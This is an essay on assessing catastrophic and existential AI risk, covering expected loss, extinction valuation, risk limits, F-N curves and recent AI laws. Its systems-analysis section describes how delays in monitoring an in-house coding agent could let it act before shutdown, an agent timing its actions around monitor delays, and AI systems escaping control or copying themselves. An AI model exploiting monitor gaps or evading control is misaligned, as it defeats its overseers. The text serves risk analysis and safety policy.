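In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a final shock. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system ever attacked anyone or disobeyed an instruction.

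The danger of slow change depends mainly on whether people would notice it and correct it. Slow change leaves time for elections, laws and protests, which is a good reason to worry less about it than about a sudden disaster. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the change itself would weaken people's ability to correct it. A company that gave up AI would lose business to its rivals, and people with less economic power would find it harder to get new laws passed. Nobody has data that could settle how strong these effects would be.

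The feedback loop between human influence and reliance on AI is hard to fit into a standard risk model. Less human influence leads to more reliance on AI, which further reduces human influence. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this loop because no variable in it can depend on itself, even indirectly.

Analysts can represent a feedback loop in a network that doesn't allow cycles by making a copy of every variable for each year. Influence in 2027 then affects reliance in 2028, which affects influence in 2029, and no arrow points back in time. But covering 20 years with a ten-variable network takes 200 variables. A shorter time horizon needs fewer copies but leaves out most of the compounding growth. If each trip round the loop takes a year and increases reliance by 10%, a one-year model shows a 10% increase, while after 20 years reliance is 6.7 times its starting level.

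Murray and colleagues look only a year ahead and do not claim that their method covers harms that spread through society over time, such as disruption to the job market. An expected loss calculated this way therefore leaves out gradual harms, however accurate its numbers are.

### Studying the whole system

Safety engineers have developed other methods for accidents in which no single part breaks. Chin recommends one of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for AI risks that involve feedback loops or cascades. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried STPA and two related methods on a realistic case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they reconstructed typical operations from public documents.

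STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as safeguards that no longer match what the AI system can do. Next, the analyst diagrams who controls what. In this case, a safety team oversees the engineers and the AI agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the company's code. The analyst then goes through each instruction in the diagram and asks how giving it wrongly, too late or not at all could be dangerous.

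A fault tree that covers only whether the monitor works would omit failures caused by delay. A safety team's order to shut down a running copy of an AI agent is useless if it comes after the agent has done the damage. The order could come late because the alert sat in a queue or because the company's rules required several people to approve the shutdown, even if every person and program worked as intended. At one action per second, an agent would complete 1,800 actions during a 30-minute delay in monitoring.

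Carlucci and colleagues applied a second method to the safety policies that developers publish. They found that the policies named nobody as responsible for some rules, and nobody with the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. The policies did name someone who could expand a system's use before a full review, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check.

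The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find ways that ordinary work can erode safety. Applying it revealed a clear shared cause, because one set of company policies governs the engineers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the threshold for alerts. If managers under pressure to work faster gradually relax those policies, all the barriers weaken together. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code before checking the code itself, which makes their judgement less independent of the agent's.

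FRAM also revealed a loop in which the agent's code becomes part of the company's software, which the agent then uses as a guide for its next task. Over months, the agent writes a growing share of the tests and examples that reviewers rely on. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it may come to have the same bias.

None of these methods produces a probability. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings by likelihood or severity because they thought estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. Other analysts could draw the diagram differently and find different hazards. The methods therefore cannot replace a risk model when a regulator needs to compare a risk with a limit, but they can show which links and missing paths the model should include. A developer could then measure some of them, for instance by recording how often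 an alert arrives only after the agent's code is in use.

FRAM is also limited for AI because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI agent that learned to time its actions around the monitor's delays would break that assumption, and the barriers could then fail together far more often than we would predict from any record of ordinary work.

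## Losses that cannot be recovered

Engineers learned from Three Mile Island, Challenger and Fukushima because people survived to investigate them. Survivors can also rebuild, and governments and insurers can compensate some of the victims. Human extinction would leave nobody to do any of this. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, draws this distinction in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists usually study shocks such as wars and recessions, after which output recovers. To include extinction, Leigh multiplies each year's welfare by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 in every later year.

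In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill the remaining 80 million too, so its death toll is only 1% higher.

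The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) extended this reasoning beyond extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently stops developing, builds an advanced civilisation with deep and permanent flaws, or builds a good one and then loses it for ever.

Even an enormous disaster need not lead to any of these outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and varied conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them could survive and adapt. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and survivors would have a 5% chance of failing to recover from it, the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in 2,000. Nobody has data on how often survivors would fail to recover, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

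### A small risk taken every year

If an activity has the same probability p of causing extinction each year, the chance that it does so within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to 9.5% over a century. A regulator who renewed a licence every year might find 0.1% acceptable each time without deciding to accept a 9.5% risk over the century. Keeping the risk over a century below 1% would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

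This formula is right when the risk comes from chance, but it can be wrong when the risk comes from our ignorance. Suppose physicists are 99.9% sure that a new collider is harmless, but if they are wrong, it will destroy the Earth the first time they switch it on. The risk is 0.1% in the first year and zero after that, so the total for the century is still 0.1%. Most real cases combine chance and ignorance.

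### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare extinction to the ruin of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. A gambler who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of going broke, and the chance approaches 100% as the gambler keeps playing. Taleb and colleagues conclude from this effect of repeated exposure that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if that ruin were inevitable.

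They also argue that permanent harm is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss, which no benefit can outweigh. Anyone who wants to risk such harm should therefore have to show with near-certainty that their action is safe.

Both arguments are overstated. The gambler's ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If a yearly extinction risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance of extinction ever happening is about 18%. The loss isn't infinite either, since the Earth will not stay habitable forever. If it were infinite, the rule could not help anyone choose, because banning a technology might also carry some tiny risk of extinction, if people turned out to need it to stop a pandemic, for instance. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss.

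Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system. This is their reply to the common objection that the rule would forbid almost everything. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's description of the precautionary principle as "avoiding everything not known to be safe". The rule doesn't cover crossing a road, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everyone else to die. Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops because these can breed with wild plants and spread. They add that trillions of small variations have occurred in nature without ending life on Earth, so the risk from changes of that kind is practically zero.

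This reply saves the rule from absurdity, but "practically zero" is a probability threshold, and someone has to judge whether a new technology falls below it. Taleb and colleagues also dismiss the claim that modified crops would prevent famine, on the grounds that hunger comes from bad economic policy. They may be right, but that is a judgement about costs and benefits, which their rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Their strongest point is that anyone who approves a risk of extinction should add up the risk over all the times people are likely to take it.

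### Extinction in an expected-loss sum

Expected loss can include extinction if the analyst gives it a price. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion. Suppose a regulator allows an activity an expected loss of at most $1 billion a year. The highest yearly probability of extinction it could accept is

$1 billion / $80 quadrillion = 1 in 80 million

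The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, which would tighten the limit to about one in 114 million. At $10 million per life, Activity B, which kills 10 million people once in a million years, would have an expected loss of $100 million a year and would pass. If it killed everyone at the same frequency, its expected loss would be 80 times the limit.

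Expected loss can therefore be a very strict standard when extinction is included in the sum. Analysts seldom include it, so critics are usually right that averages ignore extinction in practice, although the arithmetic doesn't require this. The cyber risk models described earlier could not represent damage worse than the experts had in mind. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that some of the climate models behind US policy left out extreme warming, and that no public regulatory assessment included an attempt to value the prevention of a bioterrorist attack or a disaster caused by hostile AI. The US Supreme Court has also let agencies treat some small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

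Leaving extinction out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, but the omission is understandable because the probability is so hard to estimate. By the rule of three, showing that a yearly risk is below one in 80 million would take 240 million years without an extinction. An analyst might only be able to say that the risk is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in a billion. The expected loss would then be anywhere from $80 million to $8 trillion a year, which is of little use to a regulator with a limit of $1 billion.

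### What a statistical life measures

The price of $10 million per life also has problems. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), a US agency, describes the value of a statistical life in terms of what a person would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, without any of them agreeing to die for that amount.

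The price makes sense for a very small risk of extinction. At one in 80 million, each person would pay 12.5 cents a year to remove the risk, and 8 billion people would together pay $1 billion. The price becomes less plausible as the risk grows. The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. At 50% the price would be $5 million, which very few people have. The full $80 quadrillion is more than 600 times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it to prevent extinction. It also couldn't serve as compensation afterwards, because no one would be alive to receive it.

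People who pay for safer cars expect their children, friends and country to outlive them. Their choices show how much they value their own survival in a world that carries on, but are little evidence of how much it matters that the world does. The figure also reflects American incomes. People in poorer countries would pay far less, though not because their lives matter less.

Economists can avoid impossible prices by asking what share of its consumption a society would give up to prevent a catastrophe. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and estimate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of consumption each year. Jones uses an economic model of AI risk and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the model's scenarios, even if future generations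 are given no weight.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also leaves out future generations. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents. At $10 million per life, a programme that cut this risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each American. Ord's estimates are guesses, but even if they were 100 times too high, the programme would be worth $100 per person, or more than $30 billion in total.

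### Counting future generations

None of these sums includes the loss that Parfit cared about most, all the good future lives that extinction would prevent. Ethicists disagree about whether to include it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, the absence of those future lives is also a loss.

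Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the present population. At $10 million per life, the $1 billion limit would allow a yearly extinction risk of only one in a trillion.

Two assumptions can remove nearly all of those lives from the sum. The first is that future benefits should be discounted, which economists often do at 3% to 5% a year. At 5%, all future births together count for only as much as 2 billion lives today. According to Leigh's lecture, this rate implies that one person alive now matters more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. The second assumption is that other threats will continue to put humanity at risk. If their combined extinction risk is 0.1% a year and never falls, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, with 100 billion births.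 The higher this remaining risk is, the less reason there is to spend money on removing any one threat.

Counting future generations also changes which safeguards look worthwhile. Suppose a refuge would keep 1,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. If the disaster has a 1% chance, the refuge saves ten lives on average, worth $100 million. If those 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, the refuge would also preserve humanity's future in that 1% of cases. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges, but only as much as present voters are willing to pay.

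One reason for caution about counting all future lives in expected loss is that the full sum "overshoots". If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 100 million lives. A government that acted on this calculation would let up to 100 million living people die to achieve that reduction. No electorate would accept this, and most moral philosophers would hesitate to.

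### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Bostrom described an extreme case of the same problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. In a version with lives at stake, the mugger promises to save 10^20 people in return for $10. Even if Pascal gives this only a one-in-10^15 chance of being true, paying saves 100,000 lives on average. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more. Someone who maximises expected value, and puts no ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, has to hand over the money. A regulator who reasoned this way would spend its whole budget on a very improbable threat if the described losses were large enough.

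It is surprisingly hard to find a theory that avoids this. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

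Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Reckless theories imply that it is worth giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Timid theories imply that it is sometimes wrong to take on more risk for a larger gain, however large the gain and however small the extra risk. The remaining theories imply that each option in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

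Many people will find timidity the most natural of these. The simplest way to justify it is to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes such a limit appealing by describing a future in which 100 billion people live in peace, freedom and great happiness. Few of us would give up that future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

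But an upper limit on value has strange consequences. If the universe already contained enough happiness to be close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. The importance of helping them would depend on what had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Beckstead and Thomas think a lower limit is even harder to defend, because an extra year of suffering does not seem to get less bad as total suffering grows.

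*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a $2,000 donation to one charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria, while the same donation to another has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the second charity feels wrong, but replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion must let facts about ancient Egypt affect which charity is better today. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against later critics.

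The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results, since they did without it for most of history. This seems the sensible response to Pascal's mugger, but it is less help to a regulator, who needs to know at what probability the tool stops working.

The answer may not matter much for AI at present. The expert panel's median forecast of a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is far higher than one in 10^15, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The problem arises when someone defends a project because it might reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Nobody can estimate a change that small, or even be confident that the project would not increase the risk.

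### Alternatives to expected loss

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed axioms that require a ranking of risky options to respond to rare events as well as frequent ones. The resulting formula adds a separate term for the catastrophe, which doesn't shrink with its probability:

W = λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × (value if the catastrophe happens)

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, apply the new formula to an experiment. Researchers asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and a payment of $220,000 for swallowing one. About half refused in 1998, and some said they would refuse however many pills there were. Standard theory cannot explain why someone would refuse no matter how small the risk, because at some point the money outweighs it. The new formula can explain this, since if a person's life is worth $3 million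 and λ is 0.9, taking the pill is worth at most $2.92 million, so the person always refuses.

The main objection is that the axioms do not determine λ. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would take the same person from refusing any risk of death for the $220,000 to accepting a risk of up to about 2.5%. The refusal also depends on treating life without the pill as perfectly safe. If the person could die of something else that day, the catastrophe term applies to both options. With λ at 0.9, refusing is then worth only about $2.7 million, and the person should take the pill. The same reasoning would apply to extinction if every policy, including doing nothing, carried some risk of it.

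Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, which he offers as a rule of thumb, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They can apply the rule without assigning a value to extinction, but they still have to estimate how much each option changes the probability of an OK outcome, and those are the hardest numbers to get.

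*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the rule ignores how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the threat, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% worse. If a future without that government is worth 100, the two options compare as follows:

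| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Maxipok favours the world government, although its expected value is lower. The rule would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because avoiding the worthless ones would then be almost the only way to do better. Bostrom has suggested that good civilisations might tend to converge on the best path. That seems optimistic, since a permanent dictatorship could be anywhere between very good and terrible, depending on what the dictator wanted.

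Some precautionary rules are milder than the ruin argument. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations agreement, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version forbids very little, but officials cannot tell which measures are cost-effective without estimating the risk. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because it gives no clear answer in practice. Phillips-Robins would have agencies calculate costs and benefits as usual, but also explain their reasons in words whenever the result depends on an uncertain, very small probability of a very large loss.

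## How limits on catastrophic risk are set

Regulators have to decide whether a reactor may run or a company may release an AI model, even though people disagree about the value of humanity's future. They usually set a limit in advance and then check whether the activity stays within it. They can limit several different things, and their choice determines what must be measured.

| Limit | Invented example | What someone has to measure |
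|---|---|---|
| Cap on expected harm | At most five expected deaths a year | The probability and size of every possible loss |
| Cap on the probability of a stated harm | At most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more | One point on the exceedance curve |
| Capability threshold | No release without extra safeguards if an AI model can plan a biological attack | What the AI model can do in tests |
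| Prohibition | No AI control of nuclear weapons | Whether anyone is doing it |

Measurements further down the table are easier to make but give less information about harm. A cap on expected harm covers every loss, and a $1 billion cap that includes extinction allows at most a one-in-80-million chance of extinction per year. A cap on the probability of 1,000 deaths has the same weakness as value at risk, because it counts an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills everyone. A capability threshold doesn't specify any harm or probability, so setting one requires a separate reason to think that crossing it is dangerous. A prohibition requires no estimate once it is in place, but people have to be able to tell when someone has broken it.

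### Aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that other industries use. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to once in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

The rule applies to each type of failure separately. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all such faults. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, and divided the target equally among them. An aircraft with 1,000 such types could meet the rule for each and still have ten times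 as many of these accidents as the regulators intended.

Test flights alone cannot confirm a rate this low, so engineers calculate it from the design and the failure rates of parts. Regulators also impose fixed requirements that apply however unlikely a failure is. For example, Touzet and colleagues note that an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff.

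UK nuclear regulators set two limits on a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public. Risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years. At $8 million per life, the benefit is $2.4 million, and the operator would have to buy the valve even if it cost somewhat more. Critics complain that the rule is vague about how much more.

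The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. Under these goals, the risk that someone living near a plant is killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of being killed by all other accidents.

Limits on individual risk don't depend on how many people die at once. If activities A and B each spread their risk equally over 100 million people, both would be broadly acceptable under the UK standard, even though B could kill 10 million people at once.

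### Frequency-number curves

Regulators who want to limit large accidents separately often use a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. This is an exceedance curve for deaths, which plots how often accidents kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the activity's curve has to stay below the line at every point. The line is usually straight when both axes have logarithmic scales, which means that

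F(N) = C / N^s

Here F(N) is the highest allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C sets the height of the line, and s sets how steeply it falls. The table compares two lines that both allow an accident that kills at least ten people once in 1,000 years.

| Deaths (at least) | Allowed frequency per year, s = 1 | Allowed frequency per year, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
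| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

With s = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. Activities A and B both exceed this line by a factor of 1,000, so a regulator using it would judge them equally bad. With s = 2, the larger accident has to be 100 times as rare. A still exceeds the line by a factor of 1,000, but B now exceeds it by a factor of a billion. Using the steeper line therefore means treating 10 million deaths in one event as more than a million times as bad as ten.

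Whether limits should use the steeper test is disputed. Suppose one plant kills ten people once in 2,000 years, and another kills 1,000 people once in a million years. The first has an expected loss of 0.005 deaths a year and passes both tests. The second has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths a year but fails the steeper test. A country that banned the second plant and built the first instead would have five times as many deaths on average. It is also not clear that the public would accept more expected deaths to avoid a catastrophe. Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected did not find that people try to avoid the catastrophic option.

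Defenders of a steeper line can reply that a death toll leaves out other damage, such as the collapse of public services, though it is only a rough substitute for counting that damage. Estimates are also least reliable for the largest accidents, which is a reason to want a bigger safety margin for them.

Another argument for a steeper line doesn't depend on a special aversion to catastrophe. An activity exactly on the limit line has a Pareto tail with exponent s, so when s is 1, its expected loss keeps growing with the size of the worst possible accident. The line in the table would allow about 0.06 expected deaths a year if the worst accident could kill 1,000 people, and about 0.2 if it could kill everyone on Earth. With s = 2, the total could never exceed 0.02. A regulator who cares only about expected deaths might therefore want s somewhat above 1 for a technology with no obvious ceiling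 on its harm.

Existing standards vary widely. British safety guidance from 2001 treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this limit to other death tolls with s = 1, whereas Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants use s = 2. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but acceptable frequencies for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The second plant in the example would just meet a British standard for transporting dangerous goods, but its risk would be 1,000 times the level that a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels treats as unacceptable.

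Some of this variation may reflect scope, since a limit on one scenario should be stricter than a limit on all scenarios together. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. But Koessler and colleagues also found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few had worked out the costs and benefits systematically.

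### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies reduced them. Companies' published policies mostly use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend first choosing a limit on risk, then using it to work out where to set the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

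Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Analysts think 20 groups a year will attempt an attack, and one successful attack in ten would kill that many. If the model raises each group's chance of success by p, it adds about 20 × 0.1 × p to the yearly probability, so p can be at most one in 20,000. Experts then judge which test results would indicate that much help, and those results become the capability threshold.

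A developer can check test results far more easily than a one-in-20,000 change in a terrorist's chance of success. But the threshold is reliable only if the risk model used to set it is accurate. If the risk model assumes that 20 groups will make an attempt and 200 do, an AI model that just meets the threshold adds ten times the allowed risk, and testing the AI model would not reveal the error.

Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. It can also put different dangers on the same scale, so that a company doesn't accidentally accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological attacks. But a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend because the risk is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that, for now, risk limits should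 inform decisions but not determine them, and that regulators may need to make their own estimates.

Choosing the baseline is another difficulty. If the limit on added risk is one in 10,000 and each company compares its new AI model with those already on the market, ten releases could each meet the limit. Together, they could expose the public to an added risk of nearly one in 1,000, about ten times what the limit seemed to allow.

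### What the laws require

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced AI will materially contribute to either the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people (summaries often mention only the deaths) or more than $1 billion in property damage.

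The harm must also come from a single incident in which an AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not qualify, however bad it became.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must follow the framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. The law lets developers choose the thresholds and sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, so a developer could put the chance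 of a catastrophic incident at 10% a year without exceeding any statutory limit.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying an AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier draft from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Because the standard was not numerical, courts would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, but developers would have been barred from deploying a model that exceeded that level.

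The final law does not include that ban. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General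 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose AI models pose "systemic risk", and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start in August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to model and estimate systemic risks with methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase. Signatories also agree to set tiers of risk, defined mainly by what an AI model can do, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The Code therefore includes a decision to stop, but developers choose the criteria for it.

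| Rule | Harm it covers | Numerical limit on probability | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| British safety guidance (2001) | 50 or more deaths in an industrial accident | 1 in 5,000 a year | Regulator |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, including loss of control | None | Developer |

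The British guidance and the American state laws use almost the same threshold for the number of victims, but only the British guidance limits how often such an accident may happen. The state laws define a catastrophe, which is a necessary step towards limiting its probability.

### One class for very different events

A law that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries puts 51 serious injuries, 10 million deaths and human extinction in the same class. This matters if anyone uses the probability of a catastrophe to judge whether AI is getting safer. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident that seriously injures 60 people falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the yearly chance of extinction rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. The chance of a legally defined catastrophe falls by nearly half, but expected deaths double, from about 800,000 to 1.6 million a year.

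A low floor still makes sense because laws like these mainly require companies to disclose dangers and report incidents, and a floor of a million deaths would give governments very little information. A regulator could keep the low floor for reporting and add separate probability limits for much larger harms, as an F-N curve does. SB 53 allows developers to use several tiers of thresholds but does not require it.

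### Red lines and managed risk

A red line is a prohibition that applies regardless of the expected benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. In September 2025 a public appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. Suggested red lines would forbid giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting AI systems copy themselves without permission.

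Supporters argue that some harms are too severe to accept any probability of them. Touzet and colleagues say the probability of such harms must be zero, and want developers to prove that their systems cannot cause them. They point to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which relies only on evidence that inspectors can verify, not probability estimates, to certify that a hull will stay watertight. Inspectors can check a hull's materials and test it under pressure, but Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet check an AI system this way, because developers cannot list everything it might do and it may find ways around a rule.

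A red line is most practical when it bans an action instead of an outcome. An inspector could in principle find out whether a government has connected an AI system to its nuclear launch controls. A rule that no AI system may escape human control bans an outcome, and a developer can break it without intending to or knowing beforehand that it will. To enforce that rule before the harm happens, someone has to decide which systems are too likely to escape, which again requires estimating a probability. Vague wording also makes a red line hard to apply. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right danger, but a company can't tell from it where the line is.

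The case for managed risk is that prohibitions can also lead to deaths. Suppose an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, but has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10 million people, like activity B. Its expected toll is ten deaths a year, so banning it would, on average, lead to 10,000 times as many deaths as it prevented. Aviation and nuclear power also became much safer while they kept operating, partly because engineers learned from accidents and near misses.

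This argument depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. The ban would prevent more deaths than it caused if the true probability were above one in 100. If the disaster were extinction, that threshold would be one in 80,000, even without counting future generations. No test or record available today could show that the risk from a very capable AI system is below that level, and nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone.

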